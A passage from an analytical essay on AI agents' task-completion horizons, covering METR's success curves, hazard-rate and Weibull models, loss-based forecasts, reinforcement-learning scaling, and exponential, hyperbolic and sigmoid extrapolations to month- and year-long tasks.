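As in METR's formula, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, which here is also a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model has one adjustable parameter, compared with two in METR's, and fitted the 2025 data about as well. It also makes the testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a 69th.

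| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | any | | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first published values | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
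| The same, allowing for rare failures on easy tasks | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, had already reported that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons across models. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times the value from METR's fit.

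Part of this gap comes from noisy human times and stray failures on trivial tasks. When METR corrected for both, the ratio for Opus 4.6 fell to about 5, or 4.4 without the public tasks. These corrections are very uncertain, but none of the versions METR tried brings the ratio down to 3.1. A single half-life for the whole suite therefore describes this model poorly, though the error is probably smaller than the published horizons suggest.

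### Letting the hazard rate change

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant rate with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

probability of success = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes with task length. When κ is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer an attempt has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

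Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6. With that value, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, close to the corrected ratios for Opus 4.6.

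The shape makes a large difference to success on tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. For three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives:

| Human time of the task | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 (typical agent) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
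| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low κ therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. More capable models had a larger λ, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability. Hamilton concludes that developers may have to train agents to become more reliable as a task goes on, because making models larger does not seem to have that effect.

There isn't enough data to tell whether a Weibull or a logistic curve is right. Each fitted seven of the 14 language models better, and METR found them similarly accurate on held-out tasks. The curves nearly agree between 20% and 80% success and diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic one, which makes any published figure for 99% reliability a guess. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks,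 compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

### Different tasks or a changing agent

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a κ below 1, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. METR's curve could show this effect because it compares short tasks with different, longer ones and is not based on progress through a single task. A κ below 1 is therefore not clear evidence that agents become steadier during a task, which would be the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues observed.

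Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. Its success rate falls 27 points over the first hour of task length but only 3 points over the fifth, because by then it already fails almost all the hard tasks and its success on the easy ones declines slowly. The 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, so the ratio between them is 4.5 even though the hazard rate is constant within each task.

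Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. Any logistic success curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks with constant hazard rates, from tasks whose rates fall as the agent works, or from tasks whose rates rise. So the figures for Opus 4.6 count against one half-life for the whole suite, but they are compatible with a separate half-life for each task.

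Running the same task twice can help show whether hazard rates are constant within tasks. If a task has a constant hazard rate, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2t. This is true for each task, so it is also true for an average over many tasks, whatever their difficulty. In the example, the agent succeeds twice on a two-hour task 45% of the time, the same as its success rate on four-hour tasks. Two successes would be less common than one success at twice the length if hazard rates fell within tasks, and more common if they rose.

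In METR's data they are more common. For the median leading model, requiring two successes lowers the success rate as much as making the task about 1.4 times longer in the newer suite, or 1.3 times in the older one. A constant rate implies a factor of 2. Zhao also ran a comparison limited to runs from separate batches, to avoid pairs that shared technical trouble. In that comparison, the 95% margins pointed to rising rates for all five leading models in the older suite and three of five in the newer one. When Zhao instead used every pair of runs in the newer suite but kept only tasks with measured human times, the margins pointed to rising rates for none of ten models. No model's margins pointed to falling rates.

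This undercuts the claim that agents become steadier as they work, but it is weaker evidence that they become less steady. To draw that conclusion, Zhao has to assume that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Without those assumptions, frequent double successes may only mean that an agent either can or can't do a particular task, as Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs suggests. That would also be evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly through random slips. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths with deliberately inserted errors, as Sinha and colleagues did with addition.

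### Why the 50% and 80% horizons grow together

In the first METR data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ududec (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this a puzzle in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, since one might expect reliable performance to be much harder to improve.

His model divides a task into n steps, all of them necessary. The chance of success is the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier ones went well. The surprisal of a step is minus the logarithm of its chance, which is how the pretraining loss treats a token. Because logarithms turn products into sums,

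probability of success = e^(−total surprisal)

Ududec then assumes that the total grows roughly as a power of the number of steps, c × n^α. Solving for the length at which success equals s gives

horizon at s = (−ln(s) / c)^(1/α)

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on α, because c cancels out. If c falls and α stays the same, every horizon grows by the same factor. The model is the Weibull curve in different notation. Hamilton's estimates are consistent with this uniform growth, since λ improves from model to model while κ stays about the same. Ord's constant rate is the special case α = 1.

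Ududec's other two puzzles concern the errors in METR's fit. Some groups of models do better or worse than the logistic curve predicts on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks are surprisingly easy or hard for the same models. Adding an effect for each task in his version removed the pattern among models but not the one among tasks. He describes the work as early and leaves open what a step corresponds to in an agent's actual output.

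The two horizons have since grown at different rates. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. This is weak evidence that reliability is lagging, because METR changed its task suite in between and the slope for Opus 4.6 is hard to estimate. METR's shared-slope fit forces the two horizons to grow at the same rate.

### Deriving a horizon from the loss

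None of these models contains the pretraining loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to calculate a horizon directly from the loss, using a method called the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. The more text the judge needs to decide, the better the model imitates the expert. If the judge still can't tell after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one.

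The link to loss comes from information theory. As *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) explains, the reducible loss approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real text and the model. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a token and the probability the model gives it. It is also the average evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln(9) = 2.2 in logarithms. Allowing for the times the judge stops at the wrong answer, the average is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. The expected number of tokens is therefore

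k ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

L − E is the reducible loss, and the slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Nobody had measured the slowdown, so in 2023 Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, polled its own staff and used the median answer, 53. For Chinchilla, which has a reducible loss of 0.25, this gives a k of about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

With ten times the compute, the reducible loss falls to 0.17 and k rises to about 540 tokens. That is only 1.4 times as many, or 1.5 times with the 2024 constants. The slowdown and the confidence level cancel out of this ratio, so better estimates of them wouldn't change it. With the 2022 constants, the compute needed for faster growth is enormous:

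| Growth in the horizon | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 2 times | about 100 times |
| 3.4 times (one year at a doubling time of 207 days) | about 3,400 times |
| 8 times (one year at a doubling time of four months) | about 1 million times |

Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss, which has the same effect as adding computation. Epoch AI's 2023 model assumed a baseline efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6, based on research on image recognition. If a developer also increases its actual computation tenfold every year, the combined effect is equivalent to 25 times more computation each year. That lengthens the horizon 1.6 times a year, or 1.8 times at the top of the efficiency range. For the horizon to grow eightfold a year at that rate of computation growth, methods would have to become 100,000 times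 more efficient every year. Even if more recent estimates of algorithmic progress were several times higher, most of the gap would remain.

Barnett and Besiroglu introduced k before METR's horizons existed and did not intend it to predict them. They present the method as an upper bound on the compute that a capable model needs, so faster progress doesn't contradict them. Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) identifies the central assumption as the claim that indistinguishability is sufficient for competence but not necessary. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the method, likewise notes that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell from a person. Epoch AI lowered the compute requirements to allow for this and combined them with forecasts of spending and hardware. This produced a median date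 of 2029 for AI that would transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

However, the method sets too strict a standard for predicting task horizons. A judge can use any difference as evidence, including an unusual choice of words or a variable name no human would pick, but most such differences don't affect whether a program works. The evidence can also only accumulate, because later text can't remove the clues in earlier text, whereas an agent can go back and fix a mistake, especially if its later training taught it to.

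The method is also weak because the floor E is uncertain. When the loss is close to E, a small error in E changes the horizon a lot. Yet even a favourable floor doesn't make the method work for OpenAI's models. The floor would have to be 0.74 for the horizon to lengthen eightfold as the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76, but OpenAI expects its models to reach a loss of 0.70 and below. With a floor of 0.65, the same fall lengthens the horizon only 2.3 times.

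The formula does even worse on the years before that fall. Whatever the floor is, the formula predicts almost no growth in the horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but the measured horizon grew about ninetyfold. So most of the errors that stopped GPT-4 from finishing long tasks must have been ones that developers could remove without improving the model's average next-token prediction.

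## Capability gained after pretraining

Most of the growth in task horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. It trained its models further with reinforcement learning, let them write much more before answering, and gave them better software to work in.

Capability gained after pretraining need not change the loss. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before any later training. Measuring the finished model wouldn't help much either, because the test is to predict existing code one token at a time, with no room to think. Suppose a model faced with a failing program guesses at a repair nine times out of ten and runs the tests first only once. Training that reverses those odds makes it a much better programmer, but very few tokens in a finished file depend on that choice, so the average error over the file barely changes. The error may even rise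 if the trained model writes code in a different style from the file's.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems and a program that can check each answer. The model tries every problem several times. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. In GRPO, a widely used method, each attempt counts with the weight

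weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average and the standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Say a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. Each correct attempt then has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a base model that succeeds at least occasionally, and they need harder problems as it improves.

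Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to measure how results grow with this kind of training. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. Most of the improvement comes within this ninefold increase in compute, and more of the same training adds very little after that.

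In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results for the next 50,000. This is a fairly easy test, since the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems and the compute only doubled.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one setup, using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculation raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised it, as did starting from a much larger model. Meta's Llama 4 Scout outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A flattening curve is therefore evidence about one recipe applied to one model, and developers can often change the recipe.

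It is also hard to tell early in a training run whether performance will plateau. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the one trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included coding problems bent towards a plateau. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably.

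### The price of a gain

Once a model can reason at length, it needs no further training to reason for longer. The user pays for more tokens, and the model uses them to break up the problem, try an approach, check it and start again. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this because it is measured with the model predicting each token of the test text without writing out any reasoning first.

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning are closely tied. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. The newer model did somewhat better with answers of equal length, but most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times as long.

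Ord then estimates how much each kind of compute improves performance. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In one, 100 times as much inference compute (compute at the time of use) raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. To compare both with pretraining, Ord uses two older estimates, one from board games, that 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times the training compute.

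| Growth in reinforcement learning | Growth in inference compute with the same benefit | Growth in pretraining compute with the same benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 3 times | |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times, about one GPT generation |

Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because developers had started with so little of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Each further factor of ten costs more:

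| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| from equal to 10 times | 5.5 times |
| from 10 times to 100 times | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That November, Ord expected the other leading developers to reach the same point soon, with perhaps one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning ability before then. After that, he thought, most further gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used.

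Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the estimate and the conclusion. The estimate relies on slopes read off a few points in OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms can change the slope. The best recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI managed the same improvement, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, no worse than for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost.

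Once a capability exists, its cost per use falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are.

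Epoch AI's criticism of the 10,000-fold figure is convincing, since nobody outside the companies has good data on it. The exchange rate also can't hold everywhere. A model that has had no reinforcement learning can't make good use of 100 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI notes that models couldn't do many of METR's tasks at any length of reasoning until developers did more training. Ord's point about the cost of further growth is sounder because it follows from simple arithmetic. Once reinforcement learning is the larger part of training, doing ten times as much of it raises the total cost of training nearly tenfold.

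### Software and experience during a task

The software around a model gives it tools, files for notes, and feedback on its work. None of this changes the model's parameters, so its pretraining loss is the same after 12 hours of work as it was at the start, even if it has become much better at the task.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the research arm of TikTok's owner, measured this improvement on 134 tasks, among them scientific analysis, software engineering, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each had three attempts of 12 hours. An agent could run its own tests as often as it liked and could also submit its work to a separate program, which scored it against hidden criteria and returned feedback. The average of the best scores so far followed

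S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

This is Khatri and colleagues' formula, with the starting score set to zero and hours worked replacing training compute. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β is the steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after 12. GPT-5.4 needed the full 12 hours to reach 39.3.

The researchers derive the curve from a simple picture of learning. A task consists of many parts, and solving one part makes others easier. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x, because solved parts help, and to 1 − x, because fewer remain. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so the process runs in the logarithm of time:

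dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

The solution is the S-curve above, which fits the averages extremely well (R² = 0.998). Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within one point. A close fit is partly to be expected, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps in single tasks. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, so the data support diminishing returns within a run much more firmly than they support this particular derivation.

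Running longer also gives an agent more chances to be lucky. To check for this, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best two-hour runs 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned. On 42 tasks, letting the model keep up to a million tokens of its history in view instead of 200,000 added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, even though it could store notes in files either way.

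*EdgeBench* reports that newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where all the models began with similar scores, the gain in the first two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026, and the fitted trend doubles roughly every three months. Even with similar first scores, the newer models may have known more that became useful later in the run. The models started at about 7 points out of 100, so no gain can exceed about 93, and the doubling has to stop on any fixed set of tasks.

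### A smaller training run and a better model

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, though OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

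OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model cost more and take longer, good training problems take time to build, and competitors were catching up or already ahead. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

Extra pretraining improved GPT-4.5 as much as expected, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to the benchmark results of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its results were on that trend or slightly above it.

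Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by the compute used in their final training runs would have put them in the wrong order of capability. But GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to estimates cited by Epoch AI.

### Drawing out or adding

All of this is consistent with Pachocki's view that post-training only draws out what pretraining put into the model. He thinks a better base model lets reinforcement learning achieve more. He acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the phases of training, which OpenAI states as a qualification to his account.

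The best evidence for the second part of this view comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Success after reinforcement learning followed

R = f(L) + g × (log C − log C_ref)

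L is the pretraining loss, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The slope g grew with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. Pretraining thus raised the score at any given C and made further reinforcement learning more productive. The models' ranking by loss matched their ranking by results more closely the longer they trained with reinforcement learning, with the correlation rising from 0.93 at the low end of training to 0.99 at the high end. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

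These models shared one recipe, which is the condition under which loss generally predicts test scores well. The formula also has a second term, which makes the score rise with C even when L is held fixed. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning grew too, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in that comparison.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities is harder to settle. The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

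Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 15% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Liu and colleagues found the opposite the same year, after training for much longer.

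Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, the single-attempt score rose and the 1,024-attempt score fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction on one coding benchmark.

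Some of the apparent loss of ability may be an artefact of the test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Chance therefore helps a base model that guesses widely more than a model that has settled on a wrong method.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used before and after training, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both versions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. This isn't proof of a new ability, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44%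 chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

In chess, researchers can look up the probability a model gives to every legal move without waiting for the model to play it. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. So the model already gave the correct moves some probability before reinforcement learning, as Pachocki would expect, but some were so improbable that it would hardly ever have played them.

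That difference is decisive for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model has a 5% chance of taking the right action at each. It will complete the task about once in 10 trillion attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The base model could already take every action, so it is fair to say that training elicited them. But nobody could feasibly have run enough attempts to discover that the base model could do the task, or inferred it from the loss.

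Nobody has measured how much reinforcement learning can improve a base model with a given pretraining loss. Khatri and colleagues fitted performance ceilings, but these changed when they varied the arithmetic precision or answer length.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

A forecast from loss alone in effect uses only the first term of the chess formula. Including the second requires a forecast of reinforcement-learning compute, which is difficult because companies rarely disclose it and its past growth is a poor guide. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months and be ten times as large after a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected such growth to last not much more than another year, and developers to return to larger training runs overall. The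 renewed fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits that expectation, but it isn't enough to determine how much compute went into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

A shortage of suitable problems may limit progress before compute does. Each new kind of task needs problems that a program can check, and people have to build most of them. Longer reasoning also uses chips that could otherwise serve other users. Gains on the ByteDance tasks shrank as Opus 4.8 worked longer, from 6.7 points between its second and fourth hours to 0.4 between its tenth and twelfth.

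## Exponential, faster and levelling curves fitted to the same data

Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to forecast task horizons from training inputs. Most forecasters instead plot METR's task horizons against model release dates, fit a curve and extend it. They use four families of curve: an exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, a hyperbola and a sigmoid. The fits are hard to tell apart on past horizons, but the dates they give for a year-long horizon differ by years, and a sigmoid may never reach that length.

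### What each curve assumes

Kwa and colleagues fitted the exponential,

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

with a starting horizon h₀ and a constant doubling time D. This holds if developers keep increasing computation and research effort by constant factors, and if each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase as the last. The fit had an R² of 0.98, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani recount in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), so release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the horizons ran from two seconds to about an hour, and over so wide a range a gently bending curve can score nearly as well as a straight line.

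Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, their analysis for the scenario AI 2027, also allow for faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D, then n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10 × D, however large n is, where D is the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon would mean that an agent's success rate stays above the chosen level on tasks of any length.

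Lifland gave this faster curve a probability of 45%, the exponential 45%, and a slower curve, on which every doubling takes 10% longer, 10%. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. One reason they gave for the faster curve was that horizons seemed to have doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, though they had few data points for the faster rate. The other was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether this applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

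In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes how long tasks could become easier because they can be divided. She notes that several people can hardly share the job of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. In a month-long project, though, one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory panel. If most big software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could divide up a project of any size among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

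The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues against an infinite horizon at a fixed success rate. People also succeed less often as METR's tasks get longer, so even an agent that matched them at every length would have a finite 50% horizon. This is a good argument against taking the infinity literally, but a weaker one against doubling times shortening for a while. Forecasts that AI will reach month-long or year-long tasks require only that temporary shortening.

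The choice of curve greatly affects the AI 2027 forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's central estimate was that this would require an 80% horizon of ten working years. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Reaching ten working years requires 16.3 doublings, which would take about six years on the exponential curve, three years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 14 years if each is 10% longer. In all three cases, their model then adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

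A year of new results did little to show which curve was right. With these settings, the 80% horizon should have reached about 95 minutes by March 2026 on the exponential and 115 minutes on the faster curve. METR published a value of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, but other reasonable analyses of the same results gave up to twice that. The team's own corrections changed the forecast more. According to its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing errors and weaknesses found by two critics moved the horizon model's median date, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029.

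A hyperbola also reaches infinity on a definite date:

h(t) = C / (T − t)^q

T is that date, C sets the scale, and q determines how abruptly the curve shoots up. Differentiating gives

dh/dt = k × h^(1 + 1/q)

with a constant k. On an exponential, h grows by the same percentage every year. On a hyperbola, the percentage rises as h rises, and with q = 1 it doubles whenever the horizon doubles. For that to happen, better agents would have to speed up the research that improves agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. That shows some feedback, but not that it will keep strengthening as a hyperbola requires.

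The AI 2027 rule, under which each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, is a hyperbola with q = 6.6. In general, each doubling on a hyperbola takes 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before, so doublings shorten by 29% each time when q = 2 and by 50% when q = 1.

The sigmoid levels off:

h(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r × (t − t_mid)))

M is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t_mid is the inflection date, when the horizon is half of M. After that date, the horizon gains fewer hours each month. A sigmoid describes a technology whose progress slows towards a limit, for instance because its methods are exhausted and nothing replaces them. The horizon's percentage growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − h/M), where h is the current horizon, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is still growing at 90% of its early rate. On a logarithmic chart, the curve looks almost straight until the horizon is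 within two or three doublings of the ceiling.

### From 12 hours to a month and a year of work

METR's estimate of the task horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings away. Those doublings would take 15 months at four months each, or 27 months at seven months each. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they would take 40 × (1 − 0.9^3.8), or about 13 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which would take 30 months at a constant four months each, or 22 months if the doublings keep shortening.

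The table adds a hyperbola with q = 2 and a sigmoid with a made-up ceiling of 400 hours. Both are set to start with a doubling time of about four months.

| Curve | Horizon after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 7-month doubling | 18 hours | 26 hours | 39 hours | 27 months | 52 months |
| Exponential, 4-month doubling | 24 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours | 15 months | 30 months |
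| Each doubling 10% shorter | 24 hours | 52 hours | 125 hours | 13 months | 22 months |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 24 hours | 70 hours | 815 hours | 10 months | 13 months |
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 400 hours | 23 hours | 44 hours | 79 hours | 18 months | never |

The four curves that start with the same doubling time are almost identical after four months and still close after eight. The date when the task horizon reaches a working month depends much more on the starting slope than on whether each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The slower exponential reaches that length in the spring of 2028, a year after the faster one, while shortening the doublings brings the date forward by only two months, or by eight months for a working year.

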